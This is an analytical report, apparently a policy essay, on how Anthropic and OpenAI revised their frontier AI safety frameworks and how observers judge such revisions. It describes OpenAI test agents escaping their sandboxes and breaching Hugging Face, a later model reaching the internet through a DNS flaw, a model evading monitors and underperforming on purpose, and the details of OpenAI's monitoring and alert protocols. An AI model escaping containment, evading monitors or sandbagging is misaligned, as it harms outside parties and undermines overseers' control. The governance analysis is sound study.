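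The change concerns future models. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it was already using. Anthropic also promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do.

### From stopping to explaining

Version 2.2 kept version 2.0's procedure for when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic had to use equivalent interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Interim measures could include blocking some of the model's answers, switching to a weaker model for one subject, or making automated monitoring more sensitive.

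The required pause in training could end once ASL-3 security was in place, even if the safeguards against misuse were unfinished. Anthropic expected to need the strictest measures only rarely, but promised to prepare its staff for possible pauses.

This procedure covered only ASL-3. For ASL-4, version 2.2 contained little more than the aim of stopping states from stealing the weights. A duty to pause at that level followed only from the policy's general promise.

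The promise also had an exception in a footnote, which made it less unconditional than the main text suggested. If a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", according to GovAI, and Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2.0.

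| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot show that its safeguards are adequate | Use equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | Describe the remaining risk in a Risk Report and explain whether the benefits justify it |
| A competitor goes ahead without similar safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements | No duty to delay, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if this comparison plays a major role |
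| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | The ordinary duties apply | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | The ordinary duties apply | Delay until Anthropic matches or exceeds them |

Under a third commitment about competitors, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that another company adopts, if Anthropic could introduce it at a similar cost. This commitment does not involve a delay.

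Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to build models that can greatly accelerate AI research. One competitor has strong safeguards and the other has weak ones. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. A close race with one careless company worries Anthropic most, but in that case it promises only to explain its decision.

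Even where a duty to delay might apply, Anthropic needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about models and safeguards that other companies may keep secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information. Under version 3.0, it may go ahead when it is uncertain about competitors, whereas under version 2.2 uncertainty about a model's abilities led to stronger safeguards.

### Plans, recommendations and goals

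For each threshold, Version 3.0 separately lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt and those it thinks the whole industry would need to adopt to keep the risk low. For models that can dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans for that threshold are research projects, better record-keeping, and tests of its models and safeguards, but it does not promise that these will be enough.

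Most of those plans come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic gives these examples:

- launch "moonshot" projects to find unconventional ways of protecting its systems
- develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models
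- publish proposals for regulation that becomes stricter as the risk grows.

Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress. It says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier just because it cannot meet it, and it will keep old roadmaps online so readers can check whether any goals have been made easier.

Some of the goals are easier to grade than others. Anthropic could check the second by comparing the jailbreaks its own method finds with those that bounty participants report. The goal of launching moonshot projects is vaguer, because Anthropic could claim to have met it even if it only gave two engineers a small budget.

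The Risk Reports are a firmer requirement. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significant additional risk. The reports must also cover any model Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Covering internal models is a real gain, because a model can sabotage research or be misused by an employee long before it is released.

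In a Risk Report, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic could therefore report that a model is dangerous and release it anyway. GovAI's analysts doubt that such a report would attract as much attention as a pause.

Anthropic does not have to publish the reports before each release. Under version 2.2, the board and the Trust received the relevant report before a release. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then share it "promptly". If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between two reports, it has to publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis.

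Anthropic must get external review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive a version with only legally necessary redactions. They may publish criticism of the report and of how Anthropic treated them, but they cannot block a decision. They get the report up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so their criticism may appear more than a month after the executives have approved the report.

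### The lists Anthropic called "overly rigid"

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic explains why it no longer defines safeguards for future AI Safety Levels. It "found that providing a specific list of controls is overly rigid" for abilities models do not yet have. It prefers to state what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

This is sensible in general, since fixed lists of controls become outdated. But version 2.2 had no such list for ASL-4, and since October 2024 even the ASL-3 standard had described results more than particular controls. Anthropic may have drafted a list for ASL-4 and found it unworkable, but it did not publish a draft or name a control that caused trouble.

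Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, describes a different problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the goals associated with ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract", which made the work hard to plan. More detail might have helped. An objection to rigid lists also cannot justify removing the pause, because Anthropic could still have made developers wait until they had made the required argument.

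### What each reason can support

Anthropic gave several reasons for version 3.0, and only some of them come from applying the old policy.

| Reason | Kind | Change it supports | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests could not settle whether models had crossed thresholds | Experience | Reports that describe the level of risk | Why doubt should no longer require precaution |
| The policy made the company build better safeguards | Experience | Ambitious public goals | Why models should no longer have to wait for the safeguards |
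| Writing a safeguards report in May 2025 was useful | Experience | Regular Risk Reports | Why outside review is not routine |
| Higher safeguards may be impossible for one company | Prediction | Revising those safeguards | Why the promise should go before anyone has defined them |
| Governments are slow and competitors may not hold back | Circumstance | Promises that depend on competitors | Why the old exception was not enough |

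The best-supported change is the introduction of Risk Reports. Anthropic had written something similar when it activated ASL-3, found it useful inside the company and for informing the public, and decided to write such reports regularly.

Anthropic's experience of building safeguards is harder to interpret. The company had hoped its policy would be a "forcing function", a requirement that makes people do important work they might otherwise postpone. It reports that this worked for the classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers.

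Karnofsky writes that engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure that partner companies used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy, although he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

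He argues that such pressure does not require an ironclad promise, because companies try to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they have publicly linked to safety. If that is right, a nonbinding roadmap could work too. But when Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards, its policy also prohibited it from launching models without them, so the company cannot tell from this experience how much of the pressure came from fear of embarrassment and how much from fear of losing a launch.

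Karnofsky is more critical of Anthropic's approach to security. The company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems, which make a large file of model weights slower to steal. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected less glamorous security work. This specific lesson supports spending more on general security, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic should pause when its security is inadequate.

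He also says that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic excluded such employees from the threats the standard covered in May 2025. The changelog mentioned only the threat they posed. Karnofsky's account suggests that feasibility was also a problem, though it does not show that this was why Anthropic changed the rule.

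The experience most relevant to the pause concerns honesty. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". According to GovAI, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold if doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Such a rule could do harm by discouraging a company from recognising danger.

Anthropic responded to this by reducing the consequences of declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the incentive remains, because a highly capable model can still trigger an external review or a delay. Anthropic could instead have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, which it recommends for the industry in the long run.

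### A standard Anthropic had not defined

The central weakness in Anthropic's case is that the safeguards it had tried were feasible, and it had not yet specified in any detail the ones it feared were impossible. It warned that the safeguards for higher levels "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", but acknowledged in the same sentence that those levels were "largely undefined".

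Nine months earlier, in version 2.2, Anthropic had described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", though it had specified only the ASL-3 safeguards. It did not report a failed attempt to build ASL-4 safeguards that would explain the change of view.

Its main evidence was RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, the highest standard in RAND's report on model weights, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Security Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber forces.

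However, GovAI equates the old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's level 4, one step below level 5. Anthropic also recommends roughly level 4 to the industry in version 3.0. The quotation therefore supports a warning about level 5, the most demanding standard, but does not show that level 4 was unachievable. Anthropic had said that models able to accelerate AI research dramatically might need more than ASL-4 security, so level 5 could have become relevant eventually.

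Karnofsky makes a stronger argument about the next level. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security over other work so heavily that the effect would be similar.

On this account, Anthropic could have complied with the old policy by slowing down. The rule was impractical only for a company that intended to keep developing models at close to its current speed. Whether Anthropic should keep that pace is a serious question, but the company could not answer it by building the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others go ahead, "has not yet arisen".

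Karnofsky watched staff try to plan for ASL-4 and saw that they could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste resources or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. This shows that the goal was a poor guide to planning, though part of the difficulty came from Anthropic's failure to define it.

Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would undermine the purpose of the policy. It did not discuss a limited pause, such as a promise to wait up to three months for missing safeguards. If its nearest competitor were four months behind, Anthropic would still have a month's lead after waiting three months. A short pause would give governments and outside experts time to examine the evidence, though it would not produce safeguards that take years to build.

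### Competitors and politics

The official text of version 3.0 gives a "collective action problem" as the main reason for the change, rather than lessons from implementation. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added in its announcement that governments had acted slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

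Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reason in remarks to TIME that Mowshowitz quotes. He said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn.

This may be right, but it is a judgement about other companies, and it would have been just as strong if Anthropic had never run a test or built a safeguard under its policy. The old footnote already covered the case of a competitor going ahead without safeguards. If that exception was too obscure or too hard to apply, as Anthropic could argue, the natural remedy was to move it into the main text and make it clearer.

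Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, ranks the reasons differently from the policy, which presents the revision mainly as a response to competition. He writes that the revision was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. Both explanations can be true, but they need different evidence, and Anthropic published much more about the flaws than about the disadvantages of a pause.

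### The case for admitting the limits

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He thinks binding promises about AI are harder to get right than he once believed, because the world may change in ways their writers did not foresee. A bad promise can take time from more useful safety work. It can also encourage staff to satisfy the wording while ignoring the purpose, and turn people against safety rules in general.

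He also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone while test results remain ambiguous, and expects people would mostly see it as a false alarm. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he opposes promising one in advance.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, giving their own views in GovAI's analysis, reached a similar conclusion after a more negative first reaction. They considered three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, though it believed it would then lose its place at the frontier. It could keep the promise and rely on the footnote when the time came. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the third because they thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that Anthropic would not follow.

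They objected to the second option because it would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. Version 3.0 reduces this temptation but does not remove it. Anthropic may still justify a release by comparing its models with others, but it must then publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it has done to promote regulation, both of which critics can examine.

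Williams and Freund also thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They suggested that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, or require board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither measure would force Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued, so the argument about competition does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

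### What staff had told outsiders

Anthropic is in a more awkward position to argue for honest limits if it benefited from people believing the old promise. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound them to a mast. The image comes from Ulysses, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka said staff had also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

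Outsiders cannot check these private conversations, but there is some public support for his account. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

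Another employee, Drake Thomas, thought critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context. But he conceded that many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and he included himself among those who had shown poor judgement. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, and Habryka acknowledged that Karnofsky himself had been consistent.

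Habryka called the old policy unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims and thought it was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Evidence that the rules worked badly can justify changing them, but it does not settle what Anthropic owes to people who took jobs there, or stopped criticising it, because they believed it would pause.

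Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to announce the change early than to break the promise quietly just before a release. But he argues that public anger enforced the old commitments, and that a company risks much less anger by missing a goal it has already called nonbinding. He also expects Anthropic to use its competitors as an excuse for almost any release.

He goes further and writes that Anthropic is now willing to cross dangerous thresholds first. That is too strong if Anthropic has a clear lead, because version 3.0 would then require it to delay a highly capable model. The claim is fair in a close race, where Anthropic could cross a threshold a few weeks before its competitors and have no duty to wait.

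Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he liked the emphasis on public reports, but feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. If each Risk Report found slightly more risk than the last and concluded that the increase was acceptable, Anthropic might, after five reports, accept a level of risk that it would have rejected at the start. Comparing every report with the first would help readers notice the total increase.

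### Results since February

Anthropic published its first Risk Report and roadmap with version 3.0, and another Risk Report in August. It was already piloting external review in February, although its models did not yet require it.

METR's review of the AI research section of the August report is the best evidence that outside review can add something, because it showed readers how close Anthropic was to its threshold. The review was voluntary, and Anthropic had twice made the threshold that triggers compulsory review harder to reach.

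The roadmap has been tested less, and Anthropic both sets the goals and grades its own progress. That should change now that the company has declared its AI research threshold met. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises that at this threshold it will complete significant security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and become better at finding jailbreaks than its bounty participants. It must also report on the status of this work, subject to review by at least one independent outside party. Risk Reports are due every three to six months, so the one after August's is due by February 2027. If it leaves out these results, readers will have good reason to doubt that public goals can replace conditions on release.

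Anthropic can also pause without having promised to, as it did in November 2026 when it announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models. The decision supports Karnofsky's view that a company with more freedom may still choose caution, though it is narrower than the old policy's pause in training. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself.

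## OpenAI, 2026: rewriting the framework after a security breach

OpenAI had slowed its work three months before Anthropic's pause. It gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its Preparedness Framework, and promised to revise the framework. OpenAI cited experience primarily as a reason to add requirements.

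The version of the framework that OpenAI now found insufficient was 16 months old. OpenAI had replaced the text in April 2025 and presented the new version as the product of a year's learning. Axios reported that most of the framework dates from 2023, which is true of the idea of a Critical level but not of the text.

### The gap that the breach exposed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards so that refusals would not hide what they could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, and Astra was not involved.

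OpenAI had organised version 2 around deployment. The framework covered models the company planned to release, significant agents it used only internally, and major changes to how people could use an existing model. It covered a model still in development only if forecasts justified including it. The safeguards against misalignment at the high cybersecurity level depended on large-scale internal use, and it is unclear whether a test counts as such use. OpenAI could therefore run a model with its refusals removed at a stage when the framework provided little guidance on containing it.

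But version 2 did require some security controls during development at the high level, including separate networks and isolated workloads. Part of the problem may have been that OpenAI's controls were too weak, and rewriting the framework would not fix that by itself.

OpenAI had also foreseen the danger, warning in version 2 that a model able to bypass monitoring or sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted code) could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Stein-Perlman had called the framework "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A careful reader could have found much of this gap in 2025 without a breach.

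Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI had concentrated it on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. Developers test a model because they don't know how capable it is, so they can't safely base the level of monitoring on a guess about its capability.

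The 2023 framework would probably not have prevented the breach either. It committed OpenAI to more testing during training than version 2 did, and earlier results might have corrected the underestimate. But without better isolation, more tests would also have given the models more chances to escape.

### The interim controls and their costs

OpenAI did not wait for a new framework before tightening its practice. By 18 August, it had announced these measures:

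| Measure | What OpenAI did | Cost or delay disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Halt on risky runs | Stopped frontier models in research clusters from executing code or using internet tools, then reviewed each workload before restarting it | Many Astra workloads still paused on 18 August |
| Isolated workloads | Required stronger sandboxes, and networks that stay closed if one part is compromised | "Great cost and delays", without figures |
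| Monitoring | Required it for all RL training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20% of the inference compute being monitored |
| Alerts | Aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern | No figure |
| Pause in RL training | Stopped work on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| Hold on the largest planned RL run | Waited for new safety and security requirements | Until 28 August |

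Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. The Next Web overstated the monitoring overhead when it described it as "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored runs accounted for half of OpenAI's inference compute, the overhead would be 10% of the total.

Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit in which it produces text, and pass suspicious cases to AI systems that examine its reasoning and actions. If these systems find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The alert itself can take up to 30 minutes, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after detection.

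An hour would have been fast enough in July. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with the new monitoring in place, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI tested its new rule on the incident that had exposed the old rule's weakness, which no developer had reported doing for the earlier revisions.

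OpenAI already knew how the agents had behaved when it expanded the monitoring, which weakens the replay as a test. The monitoring was tested again on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

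The monitoring had worked, but the isolation had failed again. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The report also says OpenAI has built a control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI accepted the August delays even though its main rival was not delaying. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause. OpenAI's decision weakens the claim that a company cannot slow down alone, but only slightly, because two weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky feared a pause might last.

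### What the Critical level required

Under version 2, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI had to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards also had to sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI planned a release. Version 2 described controls only for the High level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

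That update did not come in time. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later.

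It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra once the model reached the threshold, until a Critical standard existed. It stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development, but version 2 uses the word "halt".

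OpenAI could reply that in early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that the new controls were the missing standard. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to treat a model as Critical whenever it cannot rule that level out, whereas Anthropic's old policy had such a rule for its own thresholds. Version 2 also does not require OpenAI to publish the standard, but without a published version, outsiders cannot check when OpenAI completed it or whether every workload met it. OpenAI could have issued a short amendment covering only cybersecurity and left the rest of the rewrite for later.

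### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra acting without authorisation. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of misuse with cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and applies stricter limits to high-risk accounts.

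OpenAI based its test for the second danger on the breach. It gave models the hardest hacking tasks from the July evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The test applies the lesson of the breach directly, but a model may behave differently in a situation OpenAI did not think to simulate.

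Astra has also become harder to monitor. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage, and could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. It also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may have behaved better, or it may have been better at avoiding the monitors. Better behaviour is the likelier explanation, because OpenAI found evasion mostly when it had asked Astra for it.

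OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. The model itself went first to selected organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Stricter rules also burden people outside the company. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate defensive work.

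In November, OpenAI released a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few vetted customers. The company's framework still listed no controls for models at that level. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

### No new version by December

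OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 by 4 December 2026. The update it published in October was to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported. The fullest later statement of its approach is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November. Its announced practice differs from version 2 as follows:

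| Subject | Version 2 | Practice announced since August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reviews | For covered deployments, and for development if forecasts justify it | Before a model advances from research to internal use, and from there to release | Tighter |
| Monitoring | One possible safeguard | All internal deployments with tools, and most other settings | Tighter |
| Internet access | Limits are one possible safeguard | No live internet access during frontier training | Tighter |
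| Critical cyber ability | Halt development until a standard exists | Pause the work that falls short of new controls | Arguably looser |
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews every covered deployment | "May" review decisions | Unclear |

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Version 2 already called for written reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before deployment. A safety case for the research stage would extend that requirement to the kind of work in which the breach occurred. The company would have to argue in advance that a test was contained, instead of assuming it was because it did not expect the model to be very capable.

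These blog posts describe what OpenAI does in practice, so the company could reduce its monitoring without amending the framework or recording the change in a changelog. A new version of the framework would make such a reduction visible, which is a good reason not to wait until every question is settled before rewriting it.

OpenAI has also asked governments for common rules. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for harmonised frameworks for transparency and accountability, public institutions that can test models before release, and consensus safeguards that become stronger with experience. Harmonised frameworks would be most useful if developers shared capability thresholds. The Michael Dukakis Institute credited OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest but objected that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". Outsiders cannot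 tell whether it matches another developer's threshold.

The Next Web was more sceptical. It pointed out that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July, a step the company had described as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing. OpenAI will therefore have to write the next version without the team that had been responsible for the framework.

### Why this lesson came with evidence

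OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated it independently. Nothing comparable accompanied the April 2025 revision.

One likely reason is that the breach had an outside victim, Hugging Face. It could describe the attack publicly, so OpenAI could not have kept it private. But only OpenAI knew whether its persuasion tests had been useful, so no outside party could contradict its account. Lawmakers were also paying attention. A news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office described growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents at several developers.

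A breach is also easier to investigate than a burdensome rule, because it has a beginning, an end and a set of logs. This only partly excuses the thin record of 2025, because testing produces records too.

Procedure may also have mattered. OpenAI included external reporting of critical safety incidents in its Frontier Governance Framework, which exists to satisfy the law, but it no longer had even an internal duty to summarise the evidence for an amendment. A developer that must report accidents but need not justify amendments will tend to document lessons that support stricter rules better than those that support looser ones.

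Even so, the breach is not evidence for every new control. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Some respond instead to Astra's abilities. The July logs, for example, provide little evidence about how many harmless requests a public model should refuse.

The new monitoring could supply better evidence for the next revision, whether that revision tightens or loosens the framework. OpenAI can now count the alerts, the false alarms and the hours of research lost to each, and compare them with the violations it caught. If it later decides the 20% overhead is too high, it will have figures to support that decision.

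## How observers tell learning from convenient relaxation

The Hugging Face breach had an outside victim and two independent investigations, so observers could check what OpenAI had to learn from it. Developers have published much less about the problems behind their loosenings. Critics and defenders have judged those changes by asking, in various forms, seven questions:

1. Did the developer ever apply the rule?
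2. Did it document the difficulty in a form that outsiders can check?
3. Is the change no larger than the difficulty requires?
4. Did the change come just before a release that the old rule would have constrained?
5. Did the developer disclose every loosening?
6. Did something checkable replace what it removed?
7. Do its lessons ever produce stricter rules?

The answers show how well public evidence supports a developer's claim to have learned something. They cannot establish its motive, and each can mislead.

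### Whether experience supports the change

A company can learn from a rule only by following it or preparing to follow it. Outsiders can often tell from dates alone whether the company did either before changing the rule. For example, when Anthropic rewrote its ASL-3 standard in October 2024, the standard had not yet applied to any model.

This check can be too strict, because a team that spends months designing a control may discover, long before the rule takes effect, that the control cannot work. It can also be too generous to a company that ignored its own rule, because a lack of results is then no evidence that the rule was bad. Stein-Perlman believed OpenAI had ignored its promise to test fine-tuned models.

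A useful record of a difficulty contains dates, numbers and results that others can check. Because Anthropic reported that its tests had finished three days late, critics could compare the size of the problem with the size of the remedy. But insisting on such records favours problems that are easy to count. Karnofsky described pressure on staff who had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold that would bring burdensome requirements. That pressure produces almost no numbers and may matter more than a missed deadline.

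Records that a company writes before anyone proposes an amendment are more convincing than those it compiles to defend one. Anthropic once promised something close to this in version 2.2, where a passage reproduced by METR says the company will periodically publish information about possible breaches and "other implementation challenges we encounter". If a developer reported every six months how long each test had taken, it could not easily select only the figures that favoured testing less often.

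A developer can use a real difficulty as an excuse for unrelated relaxations, so it helps to compare the size of a change with the size of the problem. If a framework requires five outside reviewers and the developer can find only three who are qualified, reducing the number to three is proportionate, but abolishing outside review is not.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) favours recognising new methods if a developer can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently. If observers applied this standard, a developer that replaced a prescriptive rule would have to show that the new method protects people at least as well.

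Critics have an unfair advantage because they can always imagine a smaller change than the one the developer made, and they never have to make it work. A rule that a company has patched ten times may also be harder to follow than a new one. A smaller remedy is therefore a reason to ask why the developer rejected it, and the developer may have a good answer.

### Whether the developer has been open

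Anyone with both versions of a framework can check whether the changelog is complete. Critics such as Steven Adler have used this check successfully because it requires no inside access.

Omissions from a changelog may be due only to carelessness. Google DeepMind left out changes that made its framework stricter as well as ones that loosened it, which points to poor record-keeping. OpenAI's April 2025 changelog left out at least three loosenings: the duty to test fine-tuned models, the fixed trigger for testing and the promise of outside audits. If half of all the changes were loosenings and staff forgot three at random, there would be a one in eight chance that all three were loosenings. Even this calculation overstates the evidence against OpenAI, because critics look for omitted loosenings and rarely report omitted tightenings.

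Fully disclosing a change does not make it a good one either. When Anthropic excluded many employees from its security standard, it published a redline, but readers still could not tell whether the exclusion was safe.

When a company replaces a safety commitment with something outsiders can check, they can use it to find out whether protection has got worse. For this reason, Williams and Freund gave Anthropic credit for adding Risk Reports when it dropped its promise to pause. The danger is that a company may replace a limit on its conduct with a report that would never stop a release, even though readers can confirm that it appeared on time.

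Public goals are also a weak test if a company has almost met them when it sets them. On 2 April 2026, five weeks after publishing its safety roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching its moonshot projects and completing an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Given how quickly it met them, it was probably close to doing so when it set them. Anthropic then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for running the projects, which should be a better test.

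Experience should sometimes show that a rule was too weak, so if the lessons a company draws always reduce its own work, self-interest becomes a likely explanation. Anthropic has made some changes that add to its obligations. Version 3.2 of its policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and it required regular briefings of the Trust.

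Counting the changes that make a framework stricter or looser shows little about how much each one matters. Ten new reporting duties may burden a company less than one delayed release. A developer that began with very cautious rules could also loosen most of them because of what it honestly learned from applying them.

### Why honest amendments can come at suspicious times

A developer gains most from loosening a rule just before a release that the rule would have delayed, so critics have good reason to check when the change was made. But staff also learn most about a rule when they first have to meet it, usually while preparing a release.

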